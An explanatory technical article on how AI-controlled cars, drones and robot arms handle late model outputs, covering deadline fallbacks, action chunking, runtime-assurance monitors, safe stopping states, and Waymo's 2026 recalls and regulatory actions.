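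The median time between a model's previous request to the car and its next driving command ranged from 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1. The car spent most of its time standing still, and in one attempt it moved only 15% of the time. If it had instead kept repeating its last command at 1 m/s, it would have rolled 22 metres during a typical wait for Fable. Stopping made steering harder, because the wheel turned only once the car was rolling. A change of steering took about 4 seconds from rest, compared with 2 seconds on the move.

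Expiry times don't guarantee that the car will stop soon enough. In one attempt, Grok 4.6 sent its last command 17 seconds after its last image, and the car rolled 7.4 metres in between. It then crossed a line of cones. In its review of the attempt, the model wrote, "Expiry only starts braking; the car can still roll into a cone."

Only Astra finished the course, on its second attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol responded almost as quickly but never got past the first corner, mainly because it misjudged which side of the cones to drive on. Each model had only one trial of up to three attempts, and a safety driver ended all ten failed attempts by braking. The test shows how expiring commands work, but these results can't show how much delay contributed to the failures.

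Braking also works only if the machine can safely stay where it stops, which a drone in the air or a car on a level crossing cannot do.

### How many misses in a row

Engineers can set a limit on missed deadlines that falls between "never" and "sometimes". A weakly hard limit allows at most *m* misses in any *k* consecutive cycles, as *Global Scheduling of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Tasks using Job-Level Priority Classes* (2024) defines it. (Some papers, including the one by Xu and colleagues, use *m* for the minimum number of deadlines met.)

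Suppose a car computes a new steering command every 100 ms and may miss at most 4 deadlines in any 20 cycles. If the misses are spread out, no command stays in force for more than 200 ms, but four misses in a row keep one command in force for 500 ms. For the car leaving the bend, a single miss puts it about 1 centimetre off its path, while four in a row put it 16 centimetres off. When the misses are spread out, the controller can also correct each error before the next miss.

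Whether the car stays under control therefore depends on when the misses occur as well as how many there are. *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (2020) calculates stability from the exact pattern of met and missed deadlines, because the pattern determines how old each command is. Engineers can also add a stricter limit on consecutive misses. In the example, they might allow 4 misses in 20 cycles but no more than 2 in a row.

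Stability is also a weak test of safety. Xu and colleagues point out that a car can swerve out of its lane and still count as stable if it eventually returns to its path. They instead calculate how far missed deadlines can push a machine from the path it would otherwise have followed. They also note that a miss during a critical manoeuvre can do much more harm than one during steady driving.

Engineers could avoid all missed deadlines by making each cycle longer, but then every correction would come later. Lipari and Palopoli note that a control system sometimes performs better when allowed to miss some deadlines.

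Proving that software will stay within a weakly hard limit requires reliable bounds on its running time, which engineers often don't have for neural networks. Slow runs also tend to cluster in crowded scenes, when the car most needs new commands. A practical alternative is to count missed deadlines as the car drives and start braking when the count reaches the limit.

### Collision or standstill in simulation

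The study by Huang and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that how a machine responds to a missed deadline matters. They developed TRIAGE, a procedure for checking whether a published AI model can run on a particular vehicle before anyone spends money adapting it. One check is whether the model is fast enough for the vehicle's controller.

To see what happens when answers are late, one experiment ran several models in a driving simulator with a deadline of 500 ms. The simulator used running times measured on a real graphics processor. If a model's answer was late, the software discarded it and repeated the last command that had arrived on time. If no command had arrived on time yet, the car braked.

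SimLingo, one of the best models on the benchmark, takes a median of 598 ms to answer, so more than half of its answers were late. With the deadline, the car collided on 80% of routes in two of the simulated towns and 90% in the third, compared with 0 to 27% without a deadline in the same towns and conditions. TCP, an older model that takes 63 ms, completed about as much of its routes with the deadline as without it.

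ORION takes 1,020 ms to answer, so it missed all 36,000 of its deadlines. The car stayed at the start of all 30 routes and hit nothing. Without a deadline, ORION completed 97% of the route length.

ORION had no collisions only because its car never received a first command to repeat, so it stood still. This doesn't mean that slower models are safer. SimLingo's car also stood still when the deadline was 200 ms. At 500 ms the car moved, so some answers must have arrived on time, and the software then repeated those commands for too long.

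A car that was already driving when its answers became late would have an old command to repeat, so it would behave more like SimLingo's car than ORION's. If the rule had allowed only a few repeats before braking, SimLingo's car would probably have stopped in many of the cases where it collided. So the same late answer can cause a collision or a standstill, depending on the response engineers choose.

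### Old images and old commands

Huang and colleagues also froze the camera images at random for up to 1 or 3 seconds. The models kept making new plans from the old images, with up-to-date information about the car's own speed and position. Collisions stayed near their usual level:

| Model | Routes with a collision, normal images | Freezes of up to 1 or 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 0% | 0% |
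| TCP | 7% | 10% and 20% |
| VAD | 27% | 30% |
| UniAD | 40% | 40% |

This supports using fresh measurements of the car's own motion whenever possible. But the comparison makes old images look safer than they are. Judging by the average length and frequency of the freezes, each camera was frozen for only about 10% of the time in the milder test and 25% in the harsher one, whereas most of SimLingo's answers were late with the 500 ms deadline. Each route also had only two repetitions, so TCP's increase amounts to one or two collisions. A freeze at the moment a child ran into the road could still be fatal, even if such moments were too rare to affect the averages.

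### Why inference time is not enough

For the road trials, Huang and colleagues used a full-size electric van with an onboard computer. Its controller updated the steering every 10 ms. Command hold would have required a new command from the model at every update, and none of the camera-based models were that fast. So the van used plan tracking instead, with a deadline of 1.2 seconds for each new plan.

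Developers often report inference time, which is how long the neural network itself takes to run. The controller has to wait for the end-to-end latency, which in these trials ran from the newest camera image to the finished plan. The difference decided which models passed. All five models in the table met the deadline on inference time, but two failed when the team used the 95th percentile of end-to-end latency. Each model then drove a 143-metre route with one right turn, at up to 4 m/s (14 km/h):

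| Model | Median inference time | End-to-end latency, 95th percentile | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 50 ms | 772 ms | 5 of 5 |
| Latent-WAM | 110 ms | 884 ms | 5 of 5 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 560 ms | 1,007 ms | 4 of 5 |
| ReCogDrive | 740 ms | 1,204 ms | 0 of 5 |
| DriveVA | 1,030 ms | 1,580 ms | 0 of 5 |

LTF spent most of its time waiting for images, especially from a side camera, so a faster network would hardly have helped. Other software on the van also caused delays. When the team closed the programs that display data on screen, ReCogDrive's median inference time fell from 1,334 ms to 741 ms.

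The three models that met the deadline completed 14 of 15 trips, while the two that missed it completed none of 10. A safety driver kept a foot over the brake, and a trip counted as a failure if the driver had to take over. These results don't prove that delay caused the failures, because there were only five models and they differed in much more than speed. ReCogDrive missed the deadline by 4 ms, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge is too little to explain its failures.

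Every DriveVA plan missed the deadline, but the model's driving decisions may also have been poor. In an earlier test at up to 1.5 m/s, the team compared command hold with plan tracking using this model. The safety driver took over at about the same rate with each, four times in 7.4 minutes with command hold and three times in 6.1 minutes with plan tracking. A reviewer who didn't know which controller was in use blamed four of the seven takeovers on bad plans, two on outside causes, and one, during command hold, on an old command. At walking pace, the road tests didn't show a clear advantage for plan tracking.

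### How much delay one model could tolerate

A better test of delay is to slow down a single model. Huang and colleagues held back LTF's finished plans for up to 2 seconds before passing them to the controller. The plans kept their original timestamps, so the controller could calculate how old they were. The trips were in random order, and the safety driver didn't know which delay was in use.

| Added delay | Median age of the plan in use | Trips completed |
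|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 s | 5 of 5 |
| 0.5 s | 1.59 s | 3 of 3 |
| 1.0 s | 2.34 s | 3 of 3 |
| 2.0 s | 3.88 s | 0 of 2 |

With an extra 0.5 seconds of delay, the van still drove smoothly. With 1.0 second, the steering became jerky, but the van stayed in its lane. With 2.0 seconds, the steering wheel swung further and further from side to side until the driver took over.

LTF completed the route three times with plans that were 2.34 seconds old, about as old as DriveVA's in the earlier test, so delay alone is less likely to explain DriveVA's failures. The 1.2-second deadline also seems cautious for this route and speed, but three successes are weak evidence because a model that failed a third of its trips would still complete three in a row about 30% of the time.

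At 2.0 seconds, the van failed because its plans ran out as well as because its information was old. Each plan covered only the 4 seconds after its newest image was taken. Plans were typically 3.88 seconds old, so the van often reached the end of one before the next arrived. The controller then stopped tracking the plan and held its last command, which happened 44% of the time. Longer plans might have let the van tolerate more delay on this quiet road, but they would not have helped it react to a person who stepped out after the image was taken. The van travelled only 4 metres during each added second of delay because it was moving at 4 m/s, whereas a car at 20 m/s would travel 20 metres.

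## Pairing a slow, accurate model with a fast controller

Fallbacks help once an answer is late. Engineers can also design the software so that fewer answers are urgent. A large, slow model makes the decisions that can wait, such as how to get round a road closure, while a small, fast controller steers and brakes. A separate monitor can override both.

### One cycle at two speeds

Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s (36 km/h). Its large model takes 500 ms to turn an image into a four-second plan, and it starts on a new image as soon as it finishes the last one. A controller follows the newest plan and corrects the steering every 10 ms. A monitor watches the road ahead and can brake within 100 ms.

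The model starts on its first image at time zero, so the plan arrives at 500 ms. The controller skips the first half-second of the plan, which has already passed, and follows the rest. At 600 ms, a ball rolls into the road. The model is then working on an image from 500 ms, which doesn't show the ball. The next image, from 1,000 ms, does show it, so the first plan that avoids the ball arrives at 1,500 ms. By then the car has travelled 9 metres since the ball appeared, whereas the monitor would have braked after 1 metre.

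Tracking the old plan wouldn't have helped, so the design is safe only if some fast part of the system can handle whatever may appear while the slow part computes.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how its driverless taxis pair a fast component with a slower one. The fast component merges camera, LiDAR and radar data. The slower one is a vision-language model (VLM), a large network trained on images and text, which interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the next lane is clear, the fast component may find enough room to pass, but the VLM can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. Another network combines both outputs to plan the car's path.

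As of August 2026, vision-language models were still "too slow for real-time control" and too weak at judging space to drive on their own, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov argued for the fast component, saying that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car.

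A burning car is usually visible from far enough away that the slow model can safely take an extra second to interpret it. When something jumps out from behind a parked car, the fast controller has to respond at once, but it can brake without identifying the object exactly. Dividing the work this way works least well when the vehicle must quickly understand what a scene means. If a police officer at the roadside suddenly signals it to stop at a green light, the fast controller may detect only a person standing out of the way.

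Waymo also trains smaller networks to imitate its largest ones, which are too big to make real-time decisions in the car. This gives the fast system some of the large models' accuracy. The two posts give no running times, so they don't show how much the two speeds differ.

### Plans made of action chunks

Much published research on this problem concerns robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA is a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "fold the shirt", into movements. Zhang and Deng (2026) say in *Neuro Inspired Robotics* that one run takes 50 to 300 ms. The controllers in the robot's joints need a new target position at least every 20 ms, and some adjust the motors 1,000 times a second.

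One run of a VLA produces an action chunk, a sequence of future actions that typically covers 0.5 to 2 seconds, so the joints always have a target. But the model can't respond to anything new until the next chunk. If someone bumps the arm mid-chunk, the joint controllers push it back towards the planned position, whether or not that is sensible.

Longer chunks of actions interrupt the robot less often but require more guesswork. In *When to Switch*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that errors in long chunks concentrate where the robot changes from one kind of movement to another, such as from reaching to grasping. They trained a VLA to predict when these changes would come. On a real robot, making chunks four times as long cut waiting time to about a fifth, and the robot succeeded more often than one with ordinary training and chunks of the same length. But it also went longer without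 using a new image, a drawback that outweighs the shorter waits when people are nearby.

### Pausing or moving during the computation

In synchronous execution, the robot carries out part of a chunk, then stops and waits for the next one. Black, Galliker and Levine tested this in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) with π0.5, a VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The robot moved for half a second and then stood still for about 90 ms. With 200 ms of added delay, it stood still for more than a third of the time.

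An excavator can usually pause like this while choosing where to dig next, and a drone can hover, though this uses battery power, but a car in traffic can't stop twice a second to wait for a decision.

In asynchronous execution, the machine carries on with the old chunk while the model computes the next. This removes the pauses, but the new chunk may not continue smoothly from the old one. Suppose the old chunk takes a robot's hand over an obstacle, and the new one, computed from a slightly later image, takes it underneath. Both plans are good, but the hand is already moving up when the second arrives. Switching plans makes it jerk downwards, and averaging the two sends it towards the obstacle.

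### Real-time chunking

Black, Galliker and Levine's solution, real-time chunking, makes each new chunk continue the old one. Suppose a chunk has 16 actions and the model needs the time of four actions to compute the next chunk:

1. The software fixes the first four actions of the new chunk to those the robot will carry out from the old chunk during the computation.
2. For the next seven, the old chunk also has planned actions, but the robot can still change them. The software pulls the new actions towards the old ones, strongly at first and then less and less.
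3. The last five lie beyond the end of the old chunk, so the model generates them freely.

The method works with models that start from random numbers and refine them into a chunk over several steps. At each step, the software adjusts the draft towards the fixed actions. Image editors use a similar technique, called inpainting, to fill in a missing part of a photograph to match its surroundings.

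The team compared the methods in 480 trials over 28 hours, using a two-armed robot on six tasks that included lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. With real-time chunking, the robot worked as quickly with 200 ms of added delay as with none. With synchronous execution, it slowed steadily as the delay grew. When the software averaged overlapping chunks, an added delay of 100 ms or more made the arms shake so badly that they triggered their protective stop.

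Real-time chunking also finished tasks sooner than synchronous execution when the team didn't count the pauses, which suggests that the robot made fewer mistakes. But unlike a car that hits someone, the robot could try again after a mistake in all but one of the tasks.

A robot that moves smoothly can still react slowly, so it still needs a fast monitor. With 200 ms of added delay, the software committed the robot to its next 16 or so actions of 20 ms each, or about 320 ms of movement. If the robot took a new image every 25 actions, it could take about 0.8 seconds to respond to an event that happened just after an image.

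### What newer versions add

The nudging in real-time chunking raised the model's running time from 76 to 97 ms. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) moved that work into training. The model was trained on examples with simulated delays, so it learned to continue from fixed actions without nudging. On a real robot making espresso and folding boxes, this cut end-to-end latency from 135 to 108 ms, with similar success.

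The drawback is that engineers have to choose the range of delays in advance. In the robot tests, training covered delays of up to 200 ms. A wireless link that occasionally takes 400 ms would exceed the delays the model was trained on, so tail latency matters here too. This version also dropped the gradual pull towards the old plan, which *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) adds back to training.

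For models that engineers can't retrain, *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the compute-heavy nudging with a short formula. The formula cut computing time per chunk by more than 45% compared with real-time chunking. At the longest delay tested, its success rate in fast simulated tasks, such as throwing and catching, was 68%, compared with 61% for real-time chunking and 49% for simply switching chunks. In simulated kitchen tasks with one of the models, it beat real-time chunking by only one to three percentage points.

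These methods mainly smooth the transition from one chunk of actions to the next, but the new chunk is still based on an old image. Two other projects address that problem. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to allow for the mismatch between what it would have done and what the robot actually does during the delay, without adding running time. *FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) goes further and predicts what the camera will see by the time the new chunk starts.

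The *FutureRTC* prediction relies mostly on the robot's own planned movements, which explain most of the change in view when an arm works at a table. It has much less information to use when a pedestrian walks into the scene.

### Which tasks suffer from delay

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, measured how much delay a VLA can tolerate when its target moves. In their main simulator, a robot arm attempts four tasks:

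- **Release:** drop a package into a moving basket.
- **Set-down:** place a bowl on a moving plate.
- **Grasping:** pick up a bowl from a moving cabinet.
- **Drawer opening:** pull open a drawer in a moving cabinet.

The experiments covered three VLAs (π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2), with target speeds from almost zero to 0.2 m/s and latencies from 0 to 250 ms. Each success rate comes from 200 attempts. All three models succeed about 97% of the time in the original versions of the tasks, where the targets don't move.

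When targets were almost motionless and execution was synchronous, 200 ms of latency changed π0.5's success rate by only a few percentage points. When targets moved at 0.1 m/s, 100 ms of latency cut its success at set-down from 71.5% to 40.5%. Grasping success fell much less, from 86.5% to 74.0%.

Wen and colleagues traced the losses to stale observations and pauses. Stale observations hurt tasks that need precision. The bowl has to land within 3 cm of the plate's centre, and if the observation is 200 ms older, a plate moving at 0.1 m/s will have travelled another 2 cm. The basket's opening is 12.2 cm wide, so a 2 cm error rarely matters there.

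Pauses hurt tasks in which the robot has to keep up with the target. At 200 ms, they slowed the arm's approach to the basket by 34%, so the arm fell behind. When the robot pulls on the moving drawer, a pause lets the handle get ahead of the gripper.

### Working out the staleness

The benchmark defines staleness as the average time between taking an image and carrying out an action based on it. For synchronous execution, the formula is:

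staleness = (H − 1) ÷ 2 + L

*H* is the number of actions the robot carries out from each chunk, and *L* is the latency, counted in actions. In these tests, *H* is 5 and each action lasts 50 ms, so a latency of 100 ms makes *L* equal to 2. The first action starts two steps after the image and the fifth starts six steps after it, for an average of four steps, or 200 ms. Even with no latency, the average would be two steps, or 100 ms, because the robot carries out five actions from one image.

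The benchmark also tests two kinds of asynchronous execution. The "lazy" kind requests a new chunk just in time for the end of the current one. The "continuous" kind starts a new computation as soon as the last one finishes, which gives a staleness of (3L − 1) ÷ 2 steps. With 100 ms of latency, the three compare as follows:

| Mode | Pause after every five actions | Average staleness | Model runs per second |
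|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 100 ms | 200 ms | 2.9 |
| Lazy asynchronous | None | 200 ms | 4 |
| Continuous asynchronous | None | 125 ms | 10 |

The synchronous and lazy modes have the same staleness, so comparing them shows roughly how much the pauses reduce the success rate. In the release task at 0.1 m/s with 200 ms of latency, switching from synchronous to lazy raised success from 48.5% to 81.5% for π0.5 and from 57% to 92% for MolmoAct2. For GR00T it rose only from 30% to 32%, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

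Continuous execution improved precision when latency was short. π0.5 placed the bowl on a plate moving at 0.125 m/s in 70.0% of attempts with 50 ms of latency, but in only 51.5% with no latency and five actions per image. A fast model can therefore lose more accuracy from using each image for too long than from computation delay.

Asynchronous execution sometimes did worse than synchronous execution. When the basket hardly moved, 250 ms of latency cut π0.5's success at release from 93% to 76% with asynchronous execution, but only to 91% with synchronous execution. The asynchronous robot skips the first five actions of each chunk, which are already out of date, and carries out the next five, which are predicted further ahead and are probably less reliable.

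### Latency as extra speed

A slow model makes a target harder to hit in much the same way as a faster target does. Wen and colleagues used this to predict success from a few measurements:

equivalent speed = actual speed × (1 + a × S + b × P)

*S* is the relative increase in staleness and *P* is the number of pause steps per action. The values of *a* and *b* show how sensitive a task is to each. For π0.5 with synchronous execution, 100 ms of latency and a target at 0.1 m/s, *S* is 1, because staleness doubles from two steps to four, and *P* is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4:

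| Task | Sensitivity to staleness (a) | Sensitivity to pauses (b) | Equivalent speed without latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.13 m/s |
| Set-down | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.15 m/s |
| Grasping | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.13 m/s |
| Drawer opening | −0.03 | 1.41 | 0.15 m/s |

For π0.5, the formula's predictions were typically off by 5.7 percentage points at latencies not used to fit it. The formula fits GR00T badly and gives it some strongly negative sensitivities, which would mean that delay helps. Wen and colleagues suspect this is partly because GR00T often fails when the target merely starts in an unfamiliar place.

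The formula can help engineers decide where to run the model. In simulated set-down at 0.075 m/s, using the best mode for each system, π0.5 succeeded in 95% of attempts with the latency of a nearby server (38 ms), 84.5% with that of an onboard computer (73 ms), and 41.5% with that of a slow cloud connection (218 ms).

A small test with a real arm matched the simulations. With 267 ms of latency, the robot dropped a small bag into a bowl moving at 0.05 m/s in two of five attempts with synchronous execution, four of five with lazy execution and all five with continuous execution.

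These percentages don't apply to cars or drones. The simulated targets moved at a hundredth of a car's speed or less, and π0.5 learned from scenes in which nothing else moved, whereas driving software predicts how other road users will move. The distinction between the two causes still applies, because a vehicle that keeps moving while it computes has eliminated only one of them, the pauses.

### A simple controller that can take over

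Even when the chunks fit together well, the large model can still be wrong or late. The Simplex architecture, also called runtime assurance, limits the harm. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A safe controller can do something simple, such as stop the machine. A monitor selects which controller to use.

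Engineers then don't have to prove that the neural network is always right, but they must verify the monitor and the safe controller. The monitor must also switch early enough for the safe controller to recover. In a test that involved balancing a pendulum upright, Nesti and colleagues set the switching point by calculating how far the pendulum could tip before the safe controller could no longer bring it back. This calculation is much harder for a small rover, so they instead used a set of safe operating limits, which can include a maximum speed and a minimum distance to obstacles.

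The safe controller can also take over when the network misses a deadline. Nesti and colleagues put the neural network in one isolated part of a chip and the monitor and safe controller in another, so an overloaded network can't delay the safe controller.

Drones can use this pattern when they land. NeuroSymLand, a system described in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), converts a neural network's output about the ground into explicit facts with probabilities, then checks them against safety rules before the landing decision affects the flight.

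Aviation has a standard for this pattern, ASTM F3269, whose current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It lets manufacturers meet safety requirements by limiting what an unproven function can do in flight instead of proving the function itself during design. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain that the monitor and the recovery function (the safe controller) need the level of assurance that the unproven function would otherwise have needed. The machine may operate only in conditions where a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery works.

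Rules for the neural networks themselves are less settled. According to *GURU* (2026), European and US aviation regulators have published guidance, but the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing a joint process standard.

### The monitor's own delay and false alarms

A monitor has to be fast and accurate too. Suppose a drone flies at 10 m/s towards the edge of its permitted area, and its safe controller can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 10 metres to stop. If the monitor and motors take 200 ms to respond, that adds 2 metres, and an allowance for position error adds another metre. The monitor must therefore switch to the safe controller at least 13 metres from the edge.

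A more thorough check that takes 300 ms longer would move the takeover point back by 3 metres. If it only halves the position error, that saves half a metre, so the rougher check is better for the drone. Some monitors calculate every position the machine could reach in the next few seconds, which is more precise than using a fixed distance but can take too much computing power for a small machine.

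The 13-metre limit also causes unnecessary takeovers. The monitor intervenes at 13 metres even if the neural network was going to turn at 8, because at 8 metres it would be too late to stop if the network didn't turn. The network can avoid this by slowing down. At 5 m/s, the monitor doesn't need to take over until 4.5 metres from the edge.

Sensor errors cause other false alarms. If the satellite positioning jumps by 15 metres, the monitor may stop a drone that is far from the edge. Waiting 100 ms for confirmation would prevent some of these stops but add another metre to the takeover distance.

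Handing control back can also cause trouble. If the neural network regains control at exactly 13 metres, the drone may speed up, trigger the monitor again and keep switching between the two controllers. Engineers can prevent this by handing back control only at a greater distance, say 20 metres, but then the neural network controls less of the flight.

Monitoring a car is harder because the boundary moves. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists what existing methods check before the car follows a path: the risk of a collision, where other road users could go, the edges of the road, and whether the fallback would still work. All of these checks depend on perception. If the monitor uses the same object list as the planner, both will miss a pedestrian who isn't on it.

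At Waymo, a separate layer checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based, which departs from the original idea of a simple, verified monitor. A learned monitor may detect dangers that fixed rules miss, but it is harder to verify and may need its own backup check. In its posts, Waymo doesn't report how often the layer intervenes or is wrong.

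The harm from a false alarm depends on what the safe controller does next. A drone that hovers for two seconds is barely delayed, so its monitor can intervene sooner than a monitor that makes a car brake hard on a motorway.

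## When stopping is safe: cars, drones and heavy machines

When an answer is late, stopping the machine helps only if the stop itself is safe. That depends on four conditions:

1. A safe state exists for this machine in this place.
2. The machine can reach it without the missing answer.
3. The state stays safe for as long as the wait lasts.
4. Many machines waiting at once do not create a new hazard.

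The simulated car that never left the start under ORION's control passed all four of these, but a machine that is already moving may fail them all.

A machine may need the missing information to stop safely. If a car can no longer detect the traffic beside it, it can still brake in its own lane, but it can't safely pull over because that requires checking that the next lane is free.

Whether stopping is safe also depends on how long the machine has to wait. A drone with 15 minutes of battery left can hover through a two-second delay but not through a half-hour network failure. As with latency, engineers need to plan for the long waits rather than the average one.

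Waits are also much worse when many cars wait at the same time. Waymo's driverless fleet had 4,488 cars in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If each car stopped for one minute a day at random times, about three would be standing still at any moment, spread across the country. A shared cause, such as the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, can stop many cars in one city at once.

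The table lists a safe state for each type of machine. The times are worked examples for the speeds shown, so times for real machines will differ.

| Machine | Safe state | Time to reach it | What ends its safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at a junction | Standing behind the stop line | None if it is still there, about 3 s to clear the junction if it has entered | An emergency vehicle that needs to get past |
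| Car on a freeway at 108 km/h | Standing on a wide shoulder or off the freeway | 15 s of gentle braking, plus any lane changes | Traffic that drifts onto the shoulder, or passengers who get out |
| Multirotor drone at 15 m/s | Hovering | 3 s | Low battery, strong wind or loss of its position estimate |
| Fixed-wing drone at 20 m/s | Circling at a safe height until it can land | A few seconds to start the turn | Low battery or fuel, or other aircraft |
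| Haul truck on level ground at 40 km/h | Standing with the parking brake on | 6 s | Other vehicles on the haul road |
| Haul truck on a 10% downhill slope at 40 km/h | Standing with the parking brake on, wheels turned into the bank | 11 s | Brake failure, or wet or soft ground |
| Excavator or crane with a suspended load | Load resting on clear ground | 40 s to lower it 20 metres at 0.5 m/s | Until the load is down, wind or people underneath |

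### Cars at junctions and on freeways

The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state an automated road vehicle reaches when it can't continue its trip. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. The standard allows the car to stop in its current path or to move out of traffic first. "Minimal" therefore means the lowest risk the car can achieve in the circumstances, which may still be high.

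A car waiting to turn left is in a safe state as long as it stays behind the line. It can wait there for minutes, even the more than seven that the car in the earlier example would need, and the main drawback is that it delays the drivers behind it. Once the car has started to turn, stopping leaves it across the path of oncoming traffic, so it has to clear the junction using the information it already has. The car should therefore enter only if it can also leave without a new decision from the AI, for example because it has already checked that the exit is free.

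Stopping is riskier on a freeway because a car that stops in its lane becomes an obstacle. A driver approaching it at 30 m/s (108 km/h) who can brake at 7 m/s² needs 64 metres to stop. On a straight road with a clear view of 150 metres, that leaves 2.9 seconds to notice that the car is standing still and start braking. On a bend with a view of 80 metres, it leaves half a second, which is less than most people need.

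The car's safest response depends on which information is late. If it is waiting for route advice, it can keep driving and take a later exit. If its view of the road is missing, it can't keep driving for long or safely change lanes. It probably has to slow down in its lane with its hazard lights on, and stop there if the view doesn't return in time. A backup sensor covering the lane next to the shoulder would give it a safer option than stopping in its lane.

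### Driverless cars and first responders

On July 8, 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of the US road safety regulator, wrote to the developers of driverless systems about their cars interfering with police, firefighters and paramedics. He reported "a clear pattern" over several months (NHTSA, 2026). Cars drove directly into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

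A car that drives into an emergency scene may run over a hose or hit a firefighter, and stopping earlier would have been safer. But a car that blocks an ambulance may have stopped exactly as its designers intended, in which case stopping caused the harm. The letter has no figures for either, so it doesn't show which is more common or how many of the blocking cars were waiting for an answer.

The harm from stopping is easy to miss because it doesn't appear in the car's crash statistics. A car that stops in front of a fire engine hits nobody, but the delay can harm the person waiting for help.

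NHTSA says emergency scenes are not "edge cases", meaning situations too rare to design for. It calls the inability to respond to them a "functional insufficiency", which means the system as designed isn't good enough for its task, even if nothing has broken. The agency asked developers to work on the problem at once and planned to meet them by the end of the month. In the accompanying release, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, NHTSA also says it has started developing performance standards for automated vehicles.

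California has gone further and set time limits. Its new rules require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, as California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports. Officials can also send a company an electronic boundary around an incident, and the company then has two minutes to instruct its cars. Cars inside the boundary must leave and no others may enter, according to Sierra Daily News.

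These rules make standing still inside the boundary a violation. A car there must be able to drive out, perhaps past hoses and parked fire engines, when its software may have the lowest confidence in its decisions. An ambulance travelling at 15 m/s would cover 1.8 kilometres in the two minutes, so the car still has to get out of the way on its own when one comes up behind it.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

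In the freeway incidents that led to Waymo's 2026 recalls, by contrast, the cars mostly caused or risked harm by continuing to drive. Waymo's report on the first recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

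The report attributes the defect to failures to recognize construction zones and to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. It does not list slow computation as a cause, so a faster computer running the same software would presumably have made the same mistake.

Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated its software and resumed on June 25. The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better and give them more weight. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Like braking gently for a possible obstacle, this gives the software time to check, but it doesn't help if the software misses the construction zone entirely.

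It didn't solve the problem. According to Rivers, the documents for the next recall list eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, when cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Soon afterwards, another Waymo tried to pass a "traffic break" on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police cars do this by weaving slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic. The safe response was to slow down and stay behind the police, which didn't require stopping.

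California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. It said the company's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other US markets too, and that the halt in California was the second there that year.

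On November 19, Waymo filed the recall, covering its whole fleet. It had no software fix for the closed lanes yet, so the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. This is also a way of waiting, and it is much safer than stopping in a lane. Waymo can spend months finding a fix while its cars drive on slower roads, where stopping does less harm.

Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that a Waymo spokesperson told Newsweek the Highway 101 events involved no injuries or collisions. The company says the same of all 11 events in the recall. This is reassuring but weak evidence of safety. Even if one in ten such events led to a collision, there would be about a 31% chance of seeing none in 11 events. The DMV also had a reason to act before the first collision, because the people at risk were working on foot in a lane they believed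 was closed.

### Leaving a safe stop too early

A car can also stop correctly and then move off before it is safe. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers Waymo cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The defect description also mentions features that keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles. Software that helps a car clear the way quickly may also make it leave a stop too soon, although those features may not have been connected to the failures here.

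The software update for that recall may not have been enough. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into nearly 3,000 cars, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

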